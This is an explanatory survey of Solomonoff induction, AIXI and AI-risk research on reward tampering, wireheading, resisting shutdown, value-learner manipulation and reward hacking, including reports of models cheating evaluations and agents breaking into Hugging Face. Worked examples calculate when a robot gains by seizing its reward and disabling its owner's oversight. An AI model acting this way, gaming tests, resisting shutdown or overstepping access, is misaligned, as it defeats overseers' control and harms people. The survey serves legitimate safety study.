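Limited computing power is a serious problem for the argument. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Tom Sterkenburg's finding that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff induction. Legg's proof that every computable predictor fails completely on some computable sequence makes this finding more plausible.

An approximation might still do well on most data. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) worked out how much damage a small average error can do. A predictor could be perfect except after one opening sequence, which has a probability of one in a million and after which it guesses at random for the next million symbols. Random guessing adds at most one bit of loss per symbol on this data, so the average extra loss over all sequences is at most one bit, which no ordinary benchmark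 would reveal. But in a world that always begins with that opening, the predictor guesses for a million steps at something the ideal predictor may have worked out almost at once.

Li and Teng proved that this is about as bad as it gets. In a given environment, the extra error can grow in proportion to the average loss divided by the environment's weight, so with the universal prior it can double with every extra bit of complexity. The ideal predictor's own error grows only in proportion to the number of bits. Averaged over all environments according to their weights, however, the extra error is no more than a fixed multiple of the average loss. (For the full universal prior, Legg's proof means that no runnable predictor can keep this loss finite over an endless sequence, so the result is relevant to real models only over limited lengths.)

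This fits what people see in language models, which do very well on average but sometimes fail badly on unusual problems. It also shows why the difference between human text and all computable data matters, since a model's training data determines which problems are rare for it. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that human writing resembles the tasks people want done, while the output of random programs seldom does. Training on human text therefore makes a model more useful but less universal.

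The internet can't simply be treated as another reference machine with its own measure of simplicity, because every reference machine gives some weight to every computable pattern, and a finite collection of text doesn't contain them all. *From AGI to ASI* comes close to treating it this way when it suggests collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources. A network may still handle a pattern it has never seen, but the coin argument gives no reason to expect it.

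### A direct test and a dispute

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the whole comparison. They argue that training a model to predict the next word only fits it to whatever data it receives, and that this objective does not favour short programs, however much computing power is used.

They tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on streams of digits from a set of 177,591 programs. They compared the models with a very simple method that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this method a weight of 1/10 never uses more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 extra bits to encode the digits, compared with the method alone. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the method, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256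 digits, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind.

The models whose gap to the counting method kept growing did not behave like a mixture that includes it, which is evidence against the approximation. But the gap for the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits, as expected from a mixture that gives the method a weight between about 1/128 and 1/8,000, which Zenil and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the weight of 1/10, and the method's weight under Solomonoff's own prior might be much smaller. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and a model trained on ordinary text can reasonably predict that a string of digits will end in a space or a word.

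The two sides are closer on the main theoretical point than the title suggests. In their 2026 review, Genewein and colleagues also hold that the training data determine the mixture. Both sides can accept that training on the output of random programs would lead an ideal network to Solomonoff's predictor, and that training on arbitrary text might not. They disagree about whether the internet is varied enough to come close, and nobody has a way to measure that. Zenil and colleagues think newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra are better candidates because they also build explicit programs and models.

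### Watching and acting

Even a perfect text predictor would differ from AIXI's predictor, which forecasts the results of actions that AIXI is free to choose. Suppose a model trains on recordings of an expert who can see which of two doors hides gold and always opens that one. If the model then imitates the expert without information about where the gold is, it can only guess a door. But it will confidently predict gold behind that door, because it treats its own guess as evidence of where the gold is, as the expert's choice was in the recordings.

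The review calls this a causal delusion. Developers can correct it by letting the model act and training it on what happens. Ortega has also proposed a version of Solomonoff induction that never treats its own actions as evidence, but nobody had tested it when the review appeared in May 2026. A pretrained model is therefore at most an approximation of Solomonoff induction on text, and it needs experience of its own actions to become more like AIXI's predictor.

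Experiments with games had shown a related weakness. In one, leading models could explain how to play noughts and crosses perfectly but played it badly, and showing them up to a million tokens of expert play often didn't help. The review judged in early 2026 that models were still brittle at such tasks. That judgement now looks dated, given GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September.

A trained predictor can also replace some planning. Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish, a leading chess program, would evaluate positions from 10 million games. Without explicit search, it solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles and reached a tournament rating of 2299. Stockfish, given a twentieth of a second per move, was rated 2711. Most of the positions were new to the transformer, so it had not memorised the answers. But Stockfish had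 already done the searching to produce the evaluations used in training, much as AIXI would have done the work behind Leike and Hutter's table of moves.

### Was the theory fitted to the outcome?

A sceptic can reasonably suspect that researchers who had spent years on Solomonoff induction looked for it in whatever succeeded. Delétang and colleagues studied language models that already existed, and the theory had not specified how much text to collect or which network to use.

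Some of the argument predates the evidence. Hutter offered money for compressing Wikipedia 12 years before OpenAI's first GPT model. Ortega and colleagues explained in 2019 how a network with fixed parameters could learn a new task from its recent input, a year before GPT-3 made that ability widely known. These are better than explanations after the fact, but neither was a forecast that text prediction would lead to general AI, a question Legg and Hutter had left open in 2007.

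The theory also makes at least one prediction that failed. When the order of the data doesn't matter, an ideal Bayesian predictor's forecasts do not drift on average as it extends a series with its own guesses. Fabian Falck and colleagues found that the forecasts of leading language models did drift. The review responds that the theory predicts ideal behaviour only from an ideally trained network. That is correct, but no result could refute the theory if every failure were blamed on the network while successes still counted as support.

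Grau-Moya and colleagues expect that adding the output of random programs to ordinary training text would improve future models, and Li and Teng's results suggest it would help most with rare kinds of problem. A clear gain of this kind in a large commercial model would be stronger evidence than another good compression rate.

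## How did AIXI enter the argument about AI risk?

Writers on AI risk were less interested in AIXI's predictions than in its goal. AIXI maximises the reward it will receive, and in the real world that reward would have to reach it as a physical signal, through something like a wire or a keyboard. A capable enough agent might get more reward by taking control of the signal than by doing the task behind it, which researchers call wireheading. The argument that this would endanger people has four steps:

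1. The agent chooses whichever actions lead to the most reward.
2. Its reward arrives through a physical channel, which actions in the world can affect.
3. Controlling the channel can pay more than doing the task.
4. People who might take the channel back threaten the agent's future reward, so it pays to stop them.

AIXI satisfies step 1 by definition. Step 2 is true of any such agent that works in the real world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI's environment as sending the reward together with each observation, so the agent can act on the source of the reward. AIXI can learn about that source even though it can't model itself. Steps 3 and 4 depend on the circumstances.

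### When seizing the signal pays

Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 0.8 per step for cleaning. It could instead spend 5 steps without reward breaking into the computer that keeps its score, then give itself 1.0 per step. With *n* steps left, cleaning yields a total of 0.8*n* and breaking in yields *n* − 5, so breaking in yields more whenever more than 25 steps remain.

| Steps remaining | Honest work | Seizing the signal |
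|---|---|---|
| 10 | **8** | 5 |
| 25 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 80 | **95** |

The threshold rises if the plan might fail. If failure means that the owner switches the robot off and it earns nothing, a 90% chance of success raises the threshold from 25 steps to 45. At 80% or less, the plan never earns more than honest work, however long the robot has left. A robot too weak to succeed would therefore work honestly, and the owner could learn little from its good record about how a more capable robot with the same goal would behave.

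The robot's choice also depends on how much it discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1.0 a step that starts after a five-step delay is worth the same as 0.77 a step starting now. That is less than the reward for cleaning, so the robot keeps cleaning. With a factor of 0.99, the delayed reward is worth 0.95 a step, which is more than the reward for cleaning, so the robot takes control of its reward signal.

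Now suppose that after the break-in the owner has a 1% chance, at each step, of noticing and switching the robot off. With 1,000 steps left, the seized signal is worth only about 100, while honest work is worth 800. But if the robot can first spend 50 steps making interference impossible, it will collect 945. It would do this without disliking its owner, who enters the calculation only as a 1% risk of being switched off at each step.

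The robot in this example knows all the numbers, whereas AIXI would have to learn them. Leike and Hutter's work on bad priors showed that AIXI may never try an action that it expects to end badly, even if that expectation is wrong. The mathematics therefore implies only that AIXI will seize its reward if it predicts more reward that way.

### How the argument developed

Legg and Hutter had noticed step 3 in 2007, but they treated an agent that rewards itself as a difficulty for their framework rather than a danger to people. Their solution was to place the source of reward in the environment. In a real machine, this would not keep the reward out of the agent's reach, because the agent's actions affect the environment.

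Legg took the dangers of AI seriously from early on. He ended his 2008 thesis by asking whether building superintelligent machines is a good idea, and argued that even a small chance of their arriving in the foreseeable future is reason enough to prepare. In a June 2011 interview he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He said the chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction soon after it arrived might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. He also thought abstract safety work would be shaky until researchers had a concrete idea of how such a machine would work. That view is a reason for caution about arguments from AIXI, which Legg knew very well.

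Two papers at a conference on AGI that August turned the concern into mathematics. In "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents", Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave AIXI-like agents a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it likes. They compared four agents:

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum |
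| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached a goal | Shows itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Makes every observation the same |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations it could not have predicted | Leaves it alone, since it learns nothing from signals it wrote itself |

The goal-seeking agent, the most instructive of the four, has no reward signal to seize, but it still deludes itself because its goal concerns what it sees rather than what is true. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment could alter. If such an agent seeks reward and has access to the box, it behaves as if its only aim were to survive, because it will have the maximum reward as long as its code stays intact. These conclusions are about ideal agents, which Ring and Orseau didn't build.

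In the other paper, "Learning What to Value", Daniel Dewey argued that engineers can train a reward-maximising agent to do useful things, but its goal will still be reward, which people do not want for its own sake. The agent will be useful only while useful work is the best way for it to get reward.

Yudkowsky, who had been debating AIXI on mailing lists since at least 2003, made it a standard example for a wider audience. He compared it to the perfectly round ball in a physics problem, which is unrealistic but helps people understand messier cases. Using an ideal this way is reasonable, because a faster computer won't make a design safe if it would be dangerous even with unlimited computing power. But real systems approximate the ideal only in some respects, so they may not share the danger.

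In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a wireheading machine could be dangerous. Unlike an addict who has lost interest in the world and neglects the future, an agent that wants its reward to continue far into the future would plan ahead. It can always use more resources to protect that reward, for example by building spare hardware or extra defences.

### Six assumptions

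Cohen, Hutter and Osborne made the argument most carefully in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They start with how an agent interprets its reward. If people send an agent a large reward because something in the world pleased them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can prove it wrong.

Michael Cohen illustrates this with a magic box in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera points at the display, and a computer reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by the number on the box or by the number the camera recorded. The two numbers have always been equal until now, so the data fit both explanations.

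The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, which rules out the possibility that the reward depends on the number on the box itself. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera sees.

The argument depends on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
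2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It isn't strongly biased towards the explanation that its designers intended.
4. Testing the explanations costs it little.
5. With a wide enough choice of actions, gaining lasting control over the reward is probably possible, even if that means taking over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible at all.

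The first four lead to an agent that wants to control the signal, and the last two to one that succeeds. Cohen explains why such an agent wouldn't settle for modest security. Suppose it could raise its chance of keeping the maximum reward for a million years from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. If failure meant losing all of that reward, the improvement would be worth about nine-tenths of one year's reward. The gain is tiny, but an agent already receiving the maximum has no better use for its resources. It would use all the energy it could obtain for defences, including one against comets, and people need some of that energy to grow food.

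Cohen and Hutter summarized the conclusion for the general public in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, where they wrote that deploying such an agent would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". In an essay for a prize competition, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen assigned probabilities to the assumptions and to different possible futures, and estimated the risk of extinction at more than 35%. Six independent assumptions would each need a probability of about 84% for all of them to hold 35% of the time, which is high for claims about machines nobody has built. The risk also depends on someone building such a machine.

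### Where the assumptions are weak

Cohen gives a case in which the third assumption fails. A chess program could in principle suspect that it is running on a computer on Earth, and that its reward comes from that computer's record of the game. But the hypothesis "I am rewarded for winning" is so much simpler that a rational agent would never test the alternative. It is also hard to see how the program could run such a test, since its only actions are chess moves.

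AIXI's built-in preference for simplicity makes this more exact. Suppose the camera explanation takes 10 more bits to describe than the box explanation, so it starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Suppose too that a test means giving up one step's honest reward of 0.8, and that controlling the signal would add 0.2 a step if the camera explanation is right. The test is then worth running only if the agent expects to last for more than about 4,000 steps. With a 40-bit difference, it would have to expect to last for more than 4 trillion. Each extra bit doubles the necessary lifetime, so a strong enough bias towards the intended explanation would protect people. Cohen thinks a general agent is unlikely to have such a bias, because an agent that already understands cameras and computers needs few extra bits to suspect that its reward comes through them.

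His interviewers suggested teaching the agent the difference by having people hold up false numbers during training and press a button to mark those rewards as mistakes. Cohen replied that the agent could revise its explanation to "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which also fits the data. Many such exceptions might eventually make the camera explanation too complicated to consider, and he would like people to study whether this could work.

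Whether the second and fourth assumptions hold depends on the agent's design. Cohen says he has designed an agent that violates the second, which is one reason he thinks safe designs are possible. An agent that maximizes only its next few rewards violates the fourth, because a test uses up much of that period.

The fifth assumption has the least support. Cohen and his co-authors reason that a sufficiently capable agent with enough options can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. But the lack of a proof that something is impossible is weak evidence that it can be done. One of the interviewers pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agreed that it is very hard. He also accepts that an agent unable to take over would have good reason to behave, since people would switch it off as soon as it did anything that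 looked bad.

People might also set several advanced agents to watch one another. Cohen expects this to fail if the guards are reward maximisers too, because the strongest agent could offer them all permanent maximum reward in return for not interfering. This argument is convincing for such guards, but it doesn't apply to guards with other goals, or to ordinary software that can't accept an offer. Another objection is that training a system with reward doesn't necessarily make it seek reward, though this applies more to the systems people build than to AIXI.

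### Dangers that don't depend on reward

Much of the case for AI risk doesn't depend on anyone building a reward maximiser. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that an advanced system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goal unchanged unless its designers specifically prevent this. A machine whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, because they would help it play better.

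Omohundro made nearly the opposite prediction about the signal. An agent that wants clean rooms gains nothing from a false record of them, so it should guard against fooling itself and protect the record that a reward maximiser would falsify. Both agents would have a reason to stop their owner from switching them off, and the broader argument depends on this shared conclusion.

Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligent machine might care only about making paperclips, and its intelligence would not lead it to choose a better goal. AIXI's equation illustrates this because the part that predicts is separate from the part that adds up rewards, so one could replace the rewards with a count of paperclips and leave the predictions alone.

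The equation shows that such combinations are possible, but not which goals are likely in a trained machine, where goals and the ability to predict develop together. Bostrom's thesis has the same limit. It refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good behaviour, but estimating the probability of bad behaviour requires evidence about how people build the system.

### Holding the maximiser back

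Cohen and his co-authors discuss five proposed ways to avoid the problem, and they have concerns about all of them. Three limit how hard the agent pursues its reward:

- **Myopia.** The agent counts only its next few rewards. Like the cleaning robot with a discount factor of 0.95, it then has little reason to seize the signal, but it also can't be relied on to carry out a long project that pays off at the end.
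- **Quantilization.** The agent considers the actions a person might take and picks at random from, say, the best 1% of them. If one in a million of those actions would be a disaster, restricting the choice to the best 1% can raise the danger to one in 10,000 at most. That may still be too high for an agent that makes thousands of choices a day.
- **Risk aversion.** The agent judges each action by the worst outcome that it considers plausible. This discourages it from attempting a takeover that nobody has tried before, but it also discourages useful new ideas.

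Imitation learning drops the reward and has the agent do what a person would have done. A good imitation of a harmless person should be harmless, but it would have difficulty doing anything that people can't. The fifth proposal, inverse reinforcement learning, has the agent work out people's goals from their behaviour.

### Utility functions in place of reward

A more direct repair is to give the agent a goal of its own in the form of a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible course of events according to how desirable it is. The agent receives reward from outside, but it has the utility function built in and uses it to compare possible futures before it acts.

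In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter apply this idea to an agent whose reward comes from a program it could rewrite. Suppose the program gives a robot 1 point for each clean room, and the robot could change this to 1,000. If the robot judges the future by whatever program will be in force at the time, it will expect to gain by making the change. Everitt and his colleagues have it judge the future by its present program instead, a principle they call current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function). Rewriting the program then earns no points, because it doesn't clean any rooms.

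This stops the robot from tampering with the program, but not with the program's input. If the program counts clean rooms through a camera, the robot might still put a picture of a clean room in front of the lens. The repair can also make the robot resist correction. If its owner wants it to start cooking, a new program would mean fewer clean rooms, which is bad by the current program's standards. A designer can avoid this by having the robot plan as if its program will never change, so that it neither seeks nor resists correction.

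In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) modify AIXI to use utility functions. They want users to be able to specify its goal, because an AIXI that maximises reward would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. Their agent keeps AIXI's predictions and preference for simplicity but replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function over the whole history of actions and observations, so the environment no longer has to send any reward.

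Some utility functions have no best policy. For example, an agent might be rewarded only the first time it presses a button, with a reward of 1 − 1/*t* at step *t*. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of the history determines its value to any desired precision.

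They also have to decide what happens when a hypothesis stops making predictions, as some of AIXI's do. This could mean that the agent has died, or that it has no idea what comes next, in which case it might assume the worst. In one of their examples, an agent can take 1 unit of reward safely at every step, or try for 2 with an even chance that everything stops first. The first step's reward is multiplied by 1/2, and each later step's reward counts for half as much as the one before. Always playing safe is then worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if stopping means death. If stopping only means ignorance, the agent assumes the lowest reward this environment can give, which is 1 a step, and always taking the risk is worth 4/3. The two readings lead to opposite choices here, but they agree whenever the lowest possible reward is zero.

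Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the death reading is correct, and they say their own alternative doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. They call their analysis exploratory. They show that a universal agent without reward makes mathematical sense, which was not obvious before, but they don't identify which utility function would be safe.

Their utility functions also apply to histories of actions and observations, so Ring and Orseau's delusion box is still a threat. A designer could assign a low utility to any history in which the agent covers its camera, but would also have to anticipate every other trick. Yudkowsky's best example of this difficulty is an agent meant to make as much diamond as possible. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody knows how to give an AIXI-like agent that goal. Its hypotheses are programs that predict what it will observe, and nothing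 in those programs is labelled as diamond. A designer can easily specify the appearance of diamond, but the agent could fake that.

This kind of repair also means that an extremely capable agent could get a low universal intelligence score. An agent that pursues its own utility function may ignore the rewards used to calculate the score.

### Agents that learn what people value

Dewey's solution was to leave the utility function open. His "value learner" starts with many possible utility functions and treats its experience as evidence about which one is right. In simplified notation, it chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

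$$\sum_{h} P(h\mid a)\sum_{U} P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here $h$ is a possible history, $P(h\mid a)$ is its probability if the agent takes action $a$, and $U$ is a possible utility function. $P(U\mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right one given that history. The agent averages over possible utility functions as AIXI averages over possible environments. Bostrom later used a version of this formula in *Superintelligence*.

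A value learner has a reason to ask people what they want, but it may also have a reason to influence their answers. Suppose a household robot doesn't know whether its owner would rather have the garden weeded or the piano tuned, and it treats the owner's answer as deciding its goal. It is good at weeding, which would achieve a utility of 10, and bad at tuning, which would achieve 1. If a neutral question makes the two answers equally likely, its expected utility is 5.5. If a leading question gets the answer "weeding" 90% of the time, its expected utility is 9.1, so it will ask the leading question.

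Legg worked on this problem with Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike and Laurent Orseau in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They give the example of an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password but has an incentive to reveal it, because it indirectly earns reward when the user enters it correctly. Their strongest remedy is to make the learning process "uninfluenceable", meaning that the agent treats the right goal as a fact about the world that its actions can't change. The household robot would then treat its owner's keenness on weeding as something a leading question can't change. Such a question would only make the answer less informative, so the robot couldn't expect more than 5.5 from asking it.

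An agent can't manipulate an uninfluenceable process, but somebody still has to specify that process. In Dewey's formula this means writing down $P(U\mid h)$, the rule for inferring people's values from each experience. Inverse reinforcement learning uses behaviour as the evidence, but behaviour is ambiguous. A woman who takes the bus to work every day may enjoy the ride or be unable to afford a car. People also make mistakes and have biases that an agent could exploit, even by accident.

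Cohen and his co-authors apply their argument to any agent that learns its goal from what it observes, which includes many value learners. If the agent has to work out how the evidence relates to the goal, it may again decide that the goal is to produce the evidence. It would then get its owner to say "well done" as often as possible. Designers can prevent this by fixing a rule in advance that praise the agent has forced or faked doesn't count, but the rule must then identify such praise in situations the designers have never seen.

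## Do systems trained with reward try to maximise it?

The argument that an advanced agent would take control of its reward assumes that the agent chooses whatever leads to the most reward. AIXI does this by definition, but nobody writes such a rule into a neural network. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that training a network with reward doesn't usually create the rule either.

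AIXI receives reward along with each observation and plans to get more of it. But when language models are trained, reward is usually a number that the training program uses to decide how much to change the network, and the network never receives it. Turner compared this to a man eating pizza. The pleasure strengthens whatever thoughts led him to the pizza, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", and few of those thoughts are about pleasure.

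Under Turner's strict test, a "reward optimizer" must reliably prefer getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

### One update

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, A and B. It stores a number for each, $s_A$ and $s_B$, and chooses A with probability

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Both numbers start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The policy takes A and earns a reward of 1. The standard policy-gradient rule multiplies the reward by the step size, here 1, and by the probability of the action not taken, here 0.5. It adds the result to $s_A$ and subtracts it from $s_B$. The numbers are now 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of A has risen to about 73%.

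A reward of 0.5 would have raised the probability of A to only 62%, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 50%. If the policy takes A again and earns another 1, the probability rises to 82%. Each reward makes A more likely, but nothing in the calculation gives the policy a goal of getting reward.

Now suppose choosing B would give a reward of 100. As long as the policy never tries B, that reward doesn't affect any update, and every reward for A makes B less likely. A single early try would have made the policy almost certain to choose B. AIXI compares predicted rewards, so it could choose B without ever having tried it.

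Turner used this point against the claim that trained agents will end up wireheading. The theorems that guarantee reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward generally require the agent to keep trying every action, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Similarly, a person who never takes cocaine doesn't become addicted to it, however rewarding it would be. Turner added that a robot that already cares about putting rubbish away has a reason to leave its reward button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead. This argument assumes the robot already cares about putting rubbish away, which training may not achieve.

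Training that selects for agents that get a lot of reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects will do as well as one that seeks reward. A common objection is that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward should produce agents that want it. Turner replied that evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce animals that aim to pass them on.

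His conclusion is narrower than his title suggests, since a note he added in 2023 limits the post to policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the environment. He accepted that AIXI would kill people and then wirehead, but saw no reason to think real systems become more like AIXI as training continues.

### Three things that reward could teach

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris make a related point in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). Very different motives can all lead to behaviour that scores well in training, so a high score doesn't reveal which one a system has. Suppose a coding model earns reward whenever its program passes a set of tests. It could have learned any of the following:

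| What the model has learned | Why its programs pass the tests | What it does if the tests stop affecting its reward |
|---|---|---|
| To seek reward | Passing earns reward | Works out what earns reward now, and does that |
| To seek something correlated with reward | Passing is what it aims at | Keeps trying to pass, by new methods if necessary |
| Habits that happened to score well | Certain steps usually led to a pass | Repeats those steps, whether or not they still work |

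*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that systems behaving identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in use, depending on their motives.

A well-known video game experiment shows how to rule out one of the three possibilities. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Collecting the coin was what earned the reward, so the agent was not seeking reward. But the result doesn't show whether it was aiming for the end of the level or had merely learned a habit of running right.

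### Why a trained system might still seek reward

Turner's argument is weaker for language models than for robots trained from scratch. He thought an untrained robot was no more likely to think "this will lead to reward" than "this will lead to a blue wall", so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. A language model's pretraining text includes discussion of reward, graders and software tests, so the model can generate thoughts about what the tests will check from the start of reinforcement learning. If those thoughts help it pass, training will strengthen them. Turner said in 2022 that he had not yet analysed the effect of pretraining.

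Training on many kinds of task may favour thoughts about how to get reward. If a model trains on a thousand kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is strengthened in about a thousandth of its attempts, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. Turner raised this possibility himself, though he noted that such training selects just as strongly for models that simply do each task as specified. It has become more important since 2024 because developers now use far more reinforcement learning on language models.

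Planning can also make a system maximise reward explicitly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern Branwen's objection that many reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. One example is MuZero, which searches for moves with a high predicted reward. Even a language model that does not itself aim at reward can become part of a system that maximises it. Suppose one in 100 of the model's answers gets the top score by exploiting a flaw in the program that scores them. A user who sees one answer will get an exploiting answer 1% of the time. If the developer generates 64 answers and shows only the highest-scoring one, that rises to about 47%.

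These replies show how a trained system could come to seek reward, but only experiments can show how often it happens.

### Cheating reveals little about motive

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and all three hypotheses predict it. In one experiment from *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), researchers gave models a fake reward for using the word "absolutely". Models that reason before answering learned to exploit it sooner, but models that answer directly also ended up using the word almost as often as possible. A simple habit of using the word is enough to explain this, so the experiment doesn't show which hypothesis is right.

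Cheating by leading models is more elaborate, and it can make their abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to apply its measure of task length, the time horizon, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counted as cheating any use of bugs in the test environment or of strategies the task forbade. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and its estimate depended mostly on how it treated those attempts:

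| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. It also thought the wording of prompts and task instructions could affect how often models cheat. The evaluation shows that GPT-5.6 Sol finds unintended ways to succeed, but a model might do this because its goal is the score, because its goal is to complete the task by any means, or because similar moves worked in training.

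A model's written reasoning also gives some evidence about whether it tries to maximise reward. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that o3, one of its reasoning models, thought more about grading and oversight as reinforcement learning continued, including in games and tests of ability. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The motive they gave most often in their reasoning was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises a joint investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

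Reasoning of this kind makes blind habit a less likely explanation, because the models were working out what the scorer would accept. But it doesn't settle whether they wanted a high score for its own sake. "This will get more reward" may just be a loose way of writing "this is the right answer", or a phrase the models picked up from human writing about AI.

### The same hack under different instructions

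What a model learns depends heavily on how the trainers describe the task, not on reward alone. In a method called inoculation prompting, trainers ask the model to cheat during training and remove the request afterwards. Similarly, a student whose teacher asks her to look for loopholes in a practice exam learns something different from one who cheats without being asked, even if both give the same answers.

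*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a Qwen 2 model on coding answers that all cheated by writing the expected results into the program. With two of the four requests to cheat that were tested in the training prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions than before training, apparently because it learned to format code and follow instructions without learning to cheat in general. When half of the training answers were honest, all four requests had this effect. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse. The experiment shows that instructions affect what a model learns from examples of cheating. It doesn't show whether models seek reward, because the model learned by copying answers and received no reward.

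*Countdown-Code* (2026) applied the method to two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, in arithmetic puzzles with a loophole. With the added instruction, the models exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time. Without the instruction, they almost stopped cheating. A model that had learned to get reward by any available means should have kept looking for the loophole, so the result suggests that these models had learned a habit that depends on the instruction rather than general reward-seeking. But models this small may have been unable to find the loophole without a hint.

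Inoculation matters because learning to cheat can lead to other misbehaviour. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models rewarded for cheating in real coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated situations. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has since used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also reports that inoculation gives only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning, and that part of its effect comes from using a fixed prompt, whatever the prompt means, because a model may tie what it learns to that prompt.

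Jan Dubiński and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that common remedies can hide the wider misbehaviour without removing it, so that it returns when the context resembles the training data. Later work found that statements worded like an inoculation prompt can trigger misbehaviour even when they mean the opposite. This looks like a habit, because a model pursuing reward or some other goal would have little reason to respond to a sentence's wording and ignore its meaning.

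Beliefs that a model acquires outside the prompt have mixed effects. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a model on documents that discussed whether Claude tends to cheat but gave no examples of cheating. The model then cheated more often or less often, depending on the documents. The results are preliminary, but they show that a model can start cheating more without being rewarded for it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that implanting beliefs with synthetic documents did not protect models from the wider misbehaviour that follows reward hacking. Neither result distinguishes between the three hypotheses.

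Together, the inoculation studies support Turner's claim that reward shapes a system without automatically becoming its goal. The same successful hack can produce different dispositions, depending on how the model interpreted what it was doing.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test is to change what a model believes will earn reward and see whether its behaviour changes. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a very small version. The prompt asks for one kind of number, odd or even, but includes a field suggesting that the other kind earns a reward. Copies of o3 saved later in its reinforcement learning were more likely to follow the hint instead of the request.

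A late checkpoint followed the hint when the field was called "reward", "score" or "grade", but not when it was called "cost" or "loss". It even followed a hint written in BF, the language of the AIQ test, which it had to decode by reasoning alone. This is evidence against the behaviour being a habit tied to particular words. The set-up is so artificial that the model might have mistaken the hint for the real instruction, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt included an emphatic instruction not to.

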